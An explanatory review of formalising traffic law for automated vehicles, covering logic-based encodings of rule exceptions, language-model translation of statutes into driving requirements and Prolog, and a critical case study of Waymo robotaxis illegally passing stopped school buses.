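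Sartor and Wyner describe a simple check before a vehicle breaks a rule. If the vehicle perceives another road user it might hit, it keeps to the rules that would prevent the collision. If it perceives nobody, it may apply the rules more flexibly, for instance by speeding or not stopping at a junction. Their assumption that the sensors are trustworthy matters most here, because a cyclist hidden by a hedge leaves the vehicle with the same beliefs as an empty road. A missed detection therefore makes the vehicle more likely to break a rule.

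They also acknowledge that they have not formally defined how a justification leads to an intention. The logic does not require that breaking a rule help achieve the goal that justifies it. A car taking a patient to hospital could skip a required stop even if it would then have to wait at a closed level crossing 50 metres further on.

A safer clause would grant an exception to a named rule only if the justification was of an accepted kind, the evidence supported it, and the vehicle could not achieve the goal without breaking that rule. Each condition would need its own definition. The German arrangement avoids some of the work of defining them by having a human supervisor judge the manoeuvre.

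### Layers of exceptions and stronger rules

Another way to keep a vehicle from excusing itself is to write the conditions of each exception into the rule. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, do this for German traffic law. They use metric temporal logic, a relative of STL that works with true-or-false statements and can attach time limits to them. Their base rule is that a vehicle at an intersection with a red light must stop before the stop line. To make room for ambulances, they add an alternative:

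at an intersection with a red light ⇒ (stopped before the line) or (priority vehicle behind and crossing the line).

A car that crosses the line because it is late still violates this rule, regardless of what its software reports. Manas and Paschke also link each condition to sensor data, so a program can check a trajectory against the rule.

As written, though, the formula does not require the junction to be clear or limit how far past the line the car may go. A car that stays put with an ambulance stuck behind it also satisfies the formula, because either alternative is enough. A program that checked only this rule would detect a car that crossed the line at a red light without justification, but would miss one that should have crossed to let the ambulance through. It would need a further rule that obliges the car to make way.

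The survey by Manas and colleagues gives another example of such a layer. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and the exception permits it to get round a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The exception covers the van, but someone had to anticipate that case, and "with caution" still needs a definition.

Defeasible deontic logic structures rules differently. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. According to Collenette and colleagues, Bhuiyan and others used this logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and had experts interpret the results of simulated overtaking scenarios. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* that Queensland's rules were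 written for people and contain open-textured terms, exceptions and potential conflicts.

Dutch traffic law provides a good illustration of how one rule defeats another. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, discusses three of its rules:

1. Drivers must keep to the right.
2. Drivers in a motorway traffic jam need not keep to the right-hand lane.
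3. Drivers must follow the instructions of authorised officials.

In a traffic jam, the exception for jams overrides the duty to keep right because it is more specific, so the car may choose its lane. If a police officer then directs the car into the right-hand lane, the instruction overrides the exception because Dutch law gives officials' instructions priority over signs and rules. Each new fact changes the conclusion without anyone having to edit a rule.

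Prakken notes that a program can also convert such priorities into explicit exception clauses, like the one Sartor and Wyner add to Rule 171. He thinks this helps engineers, who can then link a design choice, such as taking the fastest lane in a jam, to a rule that already contains all its exceptions. Either method works only with exceptions that somebody has written down, and according to Prakken, neither can recognise the need for a new one.

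### "Absolute emergency"

Even an exception written into law may leave most of the decision open. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, quote a French rule that vehicles must drive on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". They consider a lorry unloading furniture in a street with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. A vehicle that obeys the rules has to wait behind the lorry.

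That phrase does not specify whether a life must be in danger, how likely the harm must be, whether the driver must first look for another way out, how long the permission lasts, or who decides that it applies. Unloading furniture does not seem to be an absolute emergency. Morignot and Nashashibi argue that, in practice, nobody would blame a driver who crossed the line safely after a reasonable wait. If so, the driver's departure from the rule is justified, but not by the written exception. Moreover, the rule they quote is about leaving the roadway, for example to drive on the pavement, but a car that crosses the line into the opposite lane is still on the roadway.

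Morignot and Nashashibi's software in effect uses a waiting time instead of a definition of an emergency. It combines an ontology, which is a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate, with if-then rules. Under these rules, a vehicle stopped behind an obstacle may move illegally into the opposite lane if that lane is clear and its "driver emotion" is "Nervous", which means that the vehicle has waited long enough. Morignot and Nashashibi leave the length of the wait to cognitive psychology, and the switch from "Relaxed" to "Nervous" to another mechanism.

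A companion rule lets a nervous vehicle pass on the pavement. The rule for the opposite lane requires the lane to be clear, but the pavement rule, as printed, does not require the pavement to be clear, although pedestrians may be walking there.

Morignot and Nashashibi acknowledge other limits of the design. They listed the illegal moves by hand instead of deriving them from traffic law. Every statement in the ontology is either true or false, so the software cannot represent a 99% chance that the lane is clear. Its logic can add conclusions but never withdraw them, so a new fact cannot cancel a duty as it does in Sartor and Wyner's version of Rule 171. A later paper, *An ontology-based model for handling rule exceptions in traffic scenes*, combines perceived data with formalised traffic rules, which Morignot and Nashashibi had left for future work.

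### Putting a number on "sufficient distance"

Open-textured terms cause the same kind of difficulty in ordinary driving. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic rules are usually imprecise so that courts can judge cases despite a lack of evidence. They argue that automated vehicles, which record the scene around them, can work with precise rules. To make the German rules precise, they combine legislation and court decisions into plain sentences that lawyers can check, then translate those sentences into logic.

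The survey by Manas and colleagues associates the paper's version of "sufficient distance" with the German half-the-speed rule of thumb, but the paper's plain-language rule contains no fixed figure. A vehicle must keep far enough back to avoid a collision even if vehicles ahead suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle behind has a set time to restore the distance.

These tests can give very different answers. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, the automated car behind reacts in 0.5 seconds, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared.

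| Reading of "sufficient distance" | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes as hard as it can | 14 metres |
| Half the speed in km/h | 50 metres |
| Car ahead stops instantly, as in a crash | 62 metres |

In the first case, both cars need the same distance to brake, so the car behind needs a gap of only 14 metres, the distance it travels before it reacts. In the last case, it needs another 48 metres to brake. The rule of thumb amounts to a gap of 1.8 seconds at any speed, which suits a human driver better than software that reacts in half a second. A court that expects 50 metres could still rule against an engineer who justifies 14 metres on physical grounds.

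Thresholds can also be based on how people drive. According to Manas and colleagues, Yu and others built a system for monitoring compliance and analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far sideways a vehicle typically moves before it interferes with others. This method gives a number where courts have not set one, but the number can reflect bad habits. If most drivers on a busy motorway follow one second behind the car in front, a gap of one second would count as sufficient under a threshold fitted to their driving.

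Court decisions have the opposite weakness. They state what the law requires, but they may be too few or too varied to derive a number from. Prakken found this in Dutch case law on liability for accidents, where he could at best identify factors that courts consider, such as bus stops, pedestrian crossings and obstructed views.

Some terms are hard to handle with either method. RoTRA lists being considerate to other road users among a car's legal duties, but Collenette and colleagues don't try to define consideration. In their simulations, a car that followed only the binding rules turned right in front of oncoming traffic, while a car that also followed the Highway Code's advice waited for a gap. The advice made the car more considerate, which suggests that specific advice can partly substitute for a definition.

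### Prakken's analysis and later work

Prakken gives several reasons why it is hard to design a vehicle that conforms to traffic law. Earlier legal software mostly helped people judge past events or plan well ahead, but a vehicle has to judge its own next action within moments, often with nobody able to check the decision. It also has to balance the law against other considerations. For example, Prakken describes passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but no traffic is approaching as illegal but socially acceptable. He therefore calls a vehicle's behaviour "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed".

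Dutch law deals with incomplete lists of exceptions through a general rule. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic. Prakken interprets it partly as an implicit exception to the specific traffic rules, so that if obeying one of them would cause danger or impede traffic, Article 5 prevails because the Act outranks the regulations that contain those rules. Lawmakers then don't have to foresee every case. This is little help to programmers, because their software has to recognise danger and impeded traffic in each scene, and Prakken considers that task too large for rule-based techniques.

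He gives the example of a Google car that California police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. In his view, the same driving would breach Article 5 in the Netherlands.

Prakken compares three ways to design a law-abiding vehicle. Engineers can try to guarantee lawful behaviour in advance, but they cannot predict every situation the vehicle will meet. They can have the vehicle reason about the law as it drives, which is Sartor and Wyner's approach, but then it must interpret vague terms by itself. Or they can train the vehicle on examples, but this doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour, so they must rely on testing. All three need a formal statement of the law, because even designers and testers must work out which other rules override a rule before they can tell what it requires.

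Prakken doubts that the models of argument from past cases developed in AI and law would help with vague terms. Many of them produce arguments for two opposing sides, whereas a vehicle needs one reliable conclusion about how to drive. He would prefer government and industry, possibly with insurers, to agree on standards that turn vague terms into definite policies.

Later work has made the most progress in stating the law formally. RoTRA covers the Highway Code's rules for cars but leaves the car to resolve conflicts between them. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Their precise definition of "sufficient distance" is the kind of policy Prakken had in mind, although researchers wrote it and no public body has to accept it.

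Sartor and Wyner's runtime clause allows for unforeseen exceptions in the logic, but the software still has no reliable way to recognise one. It is also hard to show that an encoding means what lawmakers intended. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* calls this problem unresolved and proposes formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a system against a specification. These methods can compare one formal version of a rule with another, but lawmakers expressed their intention in ordinary language, so a person still has to judge whether the first formal version is right.

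The amount of work is also an obstacle. Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand, and some rules needed more than one Prolog rule. Manas and colleagues call it daunting to encode even one jurisdiction's full traffic code and keep it up to date. They expect this to require tools that translate legal texts semi-automatically, with a person checking the results.

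## Language models that turn traffic law into driving requirements

Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about it, could automate much of the work of encoding traffic law.

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that uses the law in its original wording. A model describes the scene in front of a vehicle, the system searches Boston and Massachusetts traffic documents for passages that resemble the description, and the model judges which actions those passages allow. The team tested it on 76 pairs, each combining an invented scenario with an action. The model judged 82% of the pairs correctly without the documents and 100% with them. Without them, for example, it wrongly ruled out passing a stopped school bus on a divided road, which the state driver's manual allows. However, the team had found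 the scenarios by reading Boston's regulations and the manual, so the search was likely to find a relevant passage.

### Matching a law to a scene

A search for similar wording can return the wrong law. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a work zone, for which a search may find general speed limits instead of the specific duties that apply there. Their own system describes laws and scenes in the same vocabulary, a tree of 227 tags for road types, markings, signs, weather, other road users and so on. It gets from a statute to a driving requirement in four steps:

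1. The team split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of scene.
2. For every provision and every tag, a small language model called Qwen3-8B answers yes or no to whether the provision describes a scene that includes the tag.
3. Software describes the vehicle's surroundings with tags and adds the broader tags above each one, so a T-intersection also counts as an intersection. It retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of that provision's tags.
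4. The language model sorts each retrieved provision into mandatory or prohibited behaviour, using words such as "should" and "not allowed", and extracts the behaviour itself.

Training adjusts only a string of 20 artificial tokens for each tag and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The software adds this string to the prompt to steer the model's yes-or-no answer. Using written definitions of the tags instead made the prompts 17 times longer and worked less well.

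Jian and colleagues checked the second step against tags that people had assigned to the provisions.

| Method | Correct tags found | Assigned tags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on tagged provisions | 39.0% | 87.3% |
| Model with document search | 92.5% | 39.7% |
| Jian and colleagues' system | 95.3% | 76.3% |

The model alone often added tags for things that usually accompany what a provision mentions. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model tended to add "intersection" or "crosswalk" even when the provision specified neither. The fine-tuned model tended to miss tags that did apply, because only a few tags apply to any one provision and it learned to answer no too often.

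A provision applies only when the scene has all of its tags, so an extra tag narrows it. For example, a duty to stop at red lights that also carried the tag "intersection" would not apply at a pedestrian crossing on a straight road. A missing tag widens a provision, so a work-zone speed limit without the tag "work zone" would apply everywhere. About a quarter of the tags that the system assigned were wrong, while it missed only about one correct tag in twenty. If nobody corrected the tags, laws would probably fail to apply where they should more often than they would apply where they shouldn't.

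### What the accuracy figures measure

The last two steps had a separate test, on 5,897 scenarios from OnSite, a Chinese collection of recorded traffic. Jian and colleagues divided the scenarios into 104,608 short segments and found 896 distinct combinations of tags. They wrote the correct requirements for each combination by hand, then measured how many words the system's answers shared with theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour. The best scores among the other methods were 0.364 and 0.390. (The paper reports gains of 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are the differences between the scores, which roughly doubled.)

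The score of 0.772 measures how closely the words of the generated prohibitions match those of the correct answers, not how many prohibitions were correct. Suppose the correct answer is that the car must not "overtake a vehicle that is signalling left". The answer "overtake a vehicle that is signalling right" prohibits the wrong manoeuvre but scores 0.86, because six of its seven words match. "Pass a car indicating a left turn" is a good paraphrase but scores only 0.29. Jian and colleagues also scored pairs of neighbouring words and similarity of meaning, with results between 0.590 and 0.695. None of these scores measures how many requirements a vehicle could safely follow.

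The language model alone was much better at recalling rules than at identifying where they applied. It did well on questions from the Chinese driving-licence exam, which are worded much like the law, but scored only 0.234 and 0.152 on deriving requirements from scenes.

The team also installed the system as a monitor in vehicles at a national competition, where 20 automated driving systems drove on real roads among simulated traffic. It recorded 85% of them crossing lane markings illegally, and experts confirmed its results. The monitor had no way to exempt justified crossings.

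### Exceptions and conflicts

Rule 129 of the Highway Code bans crossing a solid line but permits drivers to cross it to pass a stationary vehicle. The first step of this design would probably turn the ban and the permission into separate provisions. Behind the stalled van, the scene has the tags for both, so the software retrieves both. The language model then has to sort them into mandatory and prohibited behaviour, but a permission is neither. If the model drops the permission, the planner receives only the ban and the car waits. If the model treats the permission as mandatory, the planner receives both a duty to cross the line and a ban on crossing it.

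The system cannot resolve such a conflict because it collects mandatory and prohibited behaviour in two lists without ranking them. A planner like that of Halder and colleagues could choose between conflicting requirements, but only if someone had assigned them priorities. Jian and colleagues leave this to future work, and write that vehicles will need more flexible ways to apply requirements when safety may justify a temporary departure from them.

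### From text to Prolog in four stages

Prolog can express an exception directly, as in Sartor and Wyner's hand-written version of the stop-sign rule. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, try to get such code from a language model with a single prompt. One of their examples is a German rule that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. The prompt takes the model, GPT-4.1, through four stages:

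1. **Roles.** The model identifies who the rule binds (a driver), the action (overtaking), the method (using the oncoming lane), the condition (a solid white line), the type of rule (a prohibition) and any exception (none here). It also lists facts that the rule takes for granted.
2. **Scene.** It describes the situation in ordinary sentences. Here, a driver behind a slower vehicle would have to cross the line to overtake.
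3. **Logic.** It writes a Prolog clause and a short explanation. The clause prohibits overtaking only when the driver does it by using an oncoming lane beyond a solid white line.
4. **Output.** It sets out the rule, roles, scene, code and explanation in a standard format for a reviewer.

The facts that the model adds in the first stage can be wrong. In this example, it added that a solid white line separates opposing flows of traffic. But several other rules in the same study concern solid lines at the edge of the carriageway, and one of those rules lets drivers cross the line. The mistake does no harm here because the clause includes a check for an oncoming lane. Without that check, the ban could also apply to edge lines.

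Zin and colleagues tested the four-stage prompt on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. They compared it with two simpler prompts, each containing 19 worked examples. One took the rules in ordinary English and the other in a loose form of Logical English. People judged whether each program ran, had the same meaning as the rule and was complete, and counted partly correct programs as incorrect. The four-stage prompt got 15 rules right, the ordinary-English prompt 12 and the Logical English prompt 11. The results for the four-stage and ordinary-English prompts differed on only five rules, with the four-stage prompt right on four of them, so a different set of rules could easily have changed the gap.

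Some errors were small changes in logic. The ordinary-English prompt produced "and" instead of "or" in a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. All three prompts failed on a rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. According to Zin and colleagues, the programs did not represent the narrow lane as the reason for the ban. The four-stage prompt also failed on two rules that the Logical English prompt got right, including a ban on crossing an edge line to park on the verge.

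The four-stage prompt correctly translated all three rules that involve exceptions. One of them allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", and a translation can be faithful to that phrase without defining an exceptional case. Zin and colleagues note that the model also produced conditions such as "safe distance" without giving a number. The model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, because Prolog has no built-in way to represent time.

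The model often captured the word "unless", but it did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. For example, one test rule prohibits any part of a vehicle or its cargo from projecting over a solid centre line. Another lets properly stored cargo do so if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. Even if each rule is translated correctly, a program that simply combined the translations could classify the same load as both prohibited and permitted.

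### How a translation can go wrong

Part of Rule 129 could look like this in Prolog, with V for the vehicle and X for whatever it needs to pass:

```
prohibited(cross(V)) :- solid_line(V), \+ permitted(cross(V)).
permitted(cross(V)) :- needs_to_pass(V, X), stationary(X), road_clear(V).
permitted(cross(V)) :- needs_to_pass(V, X), slow_cycle(X), road_clear(V).
```

The first line of code prohibits crossing a solid line unless Prolog can prove that crossing is permitted. The second permits crossing to pass something stationary when the road is clear, and the third does the same for a pedal cycle moving at 10 mph or less. A language model could make several kinds of mistakes when writing these rules.

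| Error | Change to the program | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | The second line omits `road_clear(V)` | The car may pull out into oncoming traffic |
| Invented condition | The second line adds `hazard_lights(X)` | The car waits behind a van whose lights are off |
| Scope too wide | The third line accepts any slow vehicle | The car may overtake a slow farm tractor |
| Lost exception | The second line is missing | The car waits behind every stalled van |
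| Lost priority | The first line omits `\+ permitted(cross(V))` | Crossing is both prohibited and permitted |
| Mismatched name | The second line tests `clear_road(V)` | The exception never applies, or the program stops with an error |

A syntax check shows only that a program is well formed, so it would catch a missing bracket but none of these six errors. The last error is a real possibility in the four-stage method. Zin and colleagues gave the model 60 existing names to reuse but also let it introduce new ones, and they have not yet built a process for reviewing the new ones.

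Running the program on test scenes can catch more errors. If a car is approaching in the oncoming lane, the correct program prohibits passing the van, while the program that lost the condition permits it. On a clear road both programs produce the same result, so that scene would not expose the error. The invented condition shows up only in a scene where the van's hazard lights are off, and a tester has no reason to include that scene unless they suspect the mistake.

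Conditional sentences seem to be a wider problem for this kind of translation. Steffes and Sasdelli discuss negated conditionals as a challenge for language models in the same workshop proceedings as the four-stage paper (Satoh, Borges and colleagues, *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language*, 2025).

### Checking the action instead of the reading

A language model can also help drive a vehicle without interpreting the law. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) has the model propose actions and uses formal rules to determine which of them the vehicle may carry out. The system describes the scene to the model in standard sentences, and the model returns three actions in order of preference. Each action combines a speed choice with a lane choice, such as "decelerate" and "follow the lane".

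SanDRA translates each action into temporal logic and adds the traffic rules, which researchers have already written in logic by hand. It then uses reachability analysis to compute the positions and speeds the car could reach over the next few seconds without hitting anything or breaking the formulas. If that set is empty at any moment, the car cannot perform the action safely and lawfully, and SanDRA tries the next one. If all three actions fail, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. The computed set slightly overestimates what the car can reach, so even when it is never empty, the planner must still find a trajectory within it.

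Lin and colleagues keep the rules out of the prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously, and nobody could check its implicit reasoning. In a test on 800 recorded urban scenes, they tried adding three German rules to the prompt, on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits. The model's first choice was then safe slightly more often, but its choices matched human drivers' choices no better. Since an action can avoid a collision and still break a rule, they concluded that the rules belong in the checker. But their later driving simulation put the rules in both the prompt and the checker, so its results do not come from the checker alone.

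In one scene, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second under the instruction "drive faster". The model's first two proposals, both to move into the right-hand lane, led to collisions. The third, to slow down in the same lane, was safe but could not satisfy all the rules, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car therefore made a fail-safe stop.

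That stop did not count as breaking the rule against abrupt braking "without reason", because Lin and colleagues define a fail-safe manoeuvre as a valid reason. This hand-written exception is much narrower than Sartor and Wyner's clause, which accepts any justification the vehicle asserts. The language model cannot trigger the exception by reporting an emergency, because it applies only after the checker has rejected every proposal.

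Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in simulated dense motorway traffic, with 30 runs in each of three settings. The SanDRA results below are for the version that allows for every movement other vehicles might make, instead of only the most likely one. Each range covers the results from all three settings.

| Result | DiLu | SanDRA, no rules in the checker | SanDRA, rules in the checker |
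|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 53–93% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps without a collision or violation, out of 30 | 8–12 | 13–17 | 20–21 |
| Distance travelled | 95–117 m | 86–114 m | 70–86 m |
| Steps spent on fail-safe manoeuvres | Not applicable | 4–8% | 26–27% |

With the rules in the checker, the car complied with the law more often, though it still broke at least one rule in about a third of the steps. It also braked hard in about a quarter of all steps and covered less ground. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulation, which usually started the car too close to the vehicle ahead. They mention relaxing the rules as one way to reduce the braking, but did not try it.

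Avoiding collisions also depends on other vehicles moving within the limits that the checker assumes. The quality of the checker's decisions depends on its rules. If they banned crossing solid lines with no exceptions, SanDRA would reject every proposal to pass the van.

The language model is the slowest part of the system. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, while checking took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 possible actions without a language model was faster than waiting for GPT-4o's answer. The language model is therefore useful mainly for choosing among acceptable actions, such as by following a passenger's wishes. A much smaller model that answered in 0.67 seconds might be enough for that.

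### Many jurisdictions and readable reasons

Language models might make it much less work to cover many jurisdictions. When Cai and colleagues replaced Boston's documents with Singapore's, their system correctly rejected a right turn at a red light that would have been legal in Boston. Jian and colleagues added driving requirements to maps of more than 1,500 km of road in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. They measured their system's accuracy on Chinese law, though, so the results do not show how well it interprets the law of an American state.

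In their survey, Manas and colleagues recognise this advantage but warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. They add that nobody yet knows how to certify such a system. Zin and colleagues used a setting that removes randomness from the model's answers, so the same prompt should produce the same program, but two wordings of the same rule may still produce programs that are not equivalent.

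Readable explanations have a similar limit. In the four-stage method, the same model writes the code and the explanation, so if it has misread a rule, the explanation may clearly and convincingly describe the wrong rule. Zin and colleagues reply that the record of each stage lets people trace how the model reached its result. This helps a lawyer who compares the record with the original text. They present the translation as needing no human intervention, but they also consider experts essential for validating it.

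Manas and colleagues describe an alternative that they consider safer. Legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English, and a compiler turns them into logic, always in the same way. The compiler matters because the language model in Zin and colleagues' test produced the fewest correct programs with restricted English. However, the experts would have to write every rule for every jurisdiction, which is much of the work that language models were supposed to save.

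Reviewing a model's translations may take less time than writing rules from scratch. But when 15 of 20 are correct, a reviewer has to check all 20 to find the five wrong ones.

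## Waymo and the stopped school buses

Even a perfectly encoded traffic rule depends on facts that the vehicle must establish for itself. The American school bus rule is a good example because it leaves little to interpret. When a school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its left side. Approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped. All 50 states have such a law, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, have nevertheless passed stopped school buses dozens of times.

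### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a school bus that was letting children off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove off past the stop arm on the other side. The bus may have hidden the stop arm from a car approaching from the right.

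NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It knew of only this one incident, from a media report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and after talking to the company, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

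The software put two requirements in the wrong order. In a planner like that of Halder and colleagues, this would amount to ranking "make way for priority vehicles" above "stay stopped for a school bus". Waymo's cars had been making way for priority vehicles for some time, but this caused violations only once the new prediction method began to wrongly identify stopped cars as being in the bus's way. A wrong ordering can therefore go unnoticed until engineers change a different part of the software.

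Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October, while looking into an increase in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo says the updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the school district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Since the rollout of the updates lasted until 17 November, some of the cars involved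 may still have been running the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

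On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles. "Recall" is a legal term here, and no car had to go back to a workshop. Every car had received the update more than three weeks earlier, so the filing did not change how they drove.

The refusal raised a broader question, which Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*: what criteria should a company use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its software breaks road rules? He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars. Stopping for eight hours a day would have reduced Waymo's rides and inconvenienced passengers, but the district's letter was about the safety of children in the road.

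### Violations after the update

The violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January 2026. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) describes a video of the 19 December incident, in which the car appears to slow without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. Waymo said that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that part of the problem was recognising the signals, a different fault from the one in the recall.

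On 23 January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. It expected the inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its conclusions are due in early 2027. It later added a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

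On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The agency said that most of the incidents identified in its earlier evaluation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The query will also examine what caused those later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

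### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the incidents range from 6 to 24, mainly because they cover different places, dates and kinds of event.

| Count | Place | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Austin | Violations from August to 20 November 2025 |
| 20 | Austin | Violations from August to 5 December 2025 |
| 6 | Atlanta | Incidents from May to 11 November 2025 |
| 12 | Not stated | Citations from 25 September to 14 November 2025 that Waymo linked to the recalled fault |
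| 22 to 24 | Austin | Violations from August 2025 to January 2026 |

The Austin figures are consistent with one another. The district had recorded 20 violations by 5 December, and FOX 7 Austin lists four more, for a total of 24. The Independent took its figure of 22 from a local broadcaster before the January incident, and Education Week (2026) gave 23 for the start of the NTSB inquiry. News reports kept using the figure of 19 long after it was out of date, including in November 2026.

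Waymo's 12 citations are a smaller category because they include only events that the company traced to one fault. That fault cannot explain every incident. The faulty release dates from August, but the six incidents in Atlanta began in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo reports that the update also improved other behaviour around school buses, so it may have dealt with some other causes, but it is not surprising that violations continued.

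NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update is harder to reconcile with the public record. The two districts had reported 25 incidents by 20 November 2025, nearly all from before the update was complete. If NHTSA's total includes these, its statement implies more than 20 later ones. News reports and the NTSB identify only seven: one that Austin added to its count by 5 December, three later in December, two in January and one in March.

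The agency may have counted more kinds of events. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about every alleged case nationwide, including cars that passed a bus just as the stop arm began to extend. But outsiders cannot check the total. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the document that opened the query lists eight citations from Austin and treats the total as confidential.

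### The exchange on 12 January

The NTSB described one incident in detail in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, released on 3 March 2026. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, an Austin school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and nothing dividing the two directions, so an exception for divided roads, like the one in the Massachusetts driver's manual, would not have applied.

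An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. What followed happened in this order:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
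6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger cars. Nobody was hit. (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) appears to place the exchange on 14 January and reports that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB places it on 12 January and gives no reason for the question.)

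The car broke the law, but the exchange suggests that its software was not weighing up whether to break it. The duty to stay stopped has conditions, which could look like this in the Prolog notation used for the stop-sign rule:

```
must_stay_stopped(V) :- facing(V, B), school_bus(B), stopped(B), signals_active(B).
```

The car asked about two of these conditions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. If it accepted the "No", it could no longer derive the duty to stop, so it had no duty to make an exception to. Driving on would have been lawful if the signals had really been off. Based on that answer, the car didn't need a justification that Sartor and Wyner's runtime clause would accept, such as taking a patient to hospital. It departed from the rule without justification because it failed to establish that the rule applied.

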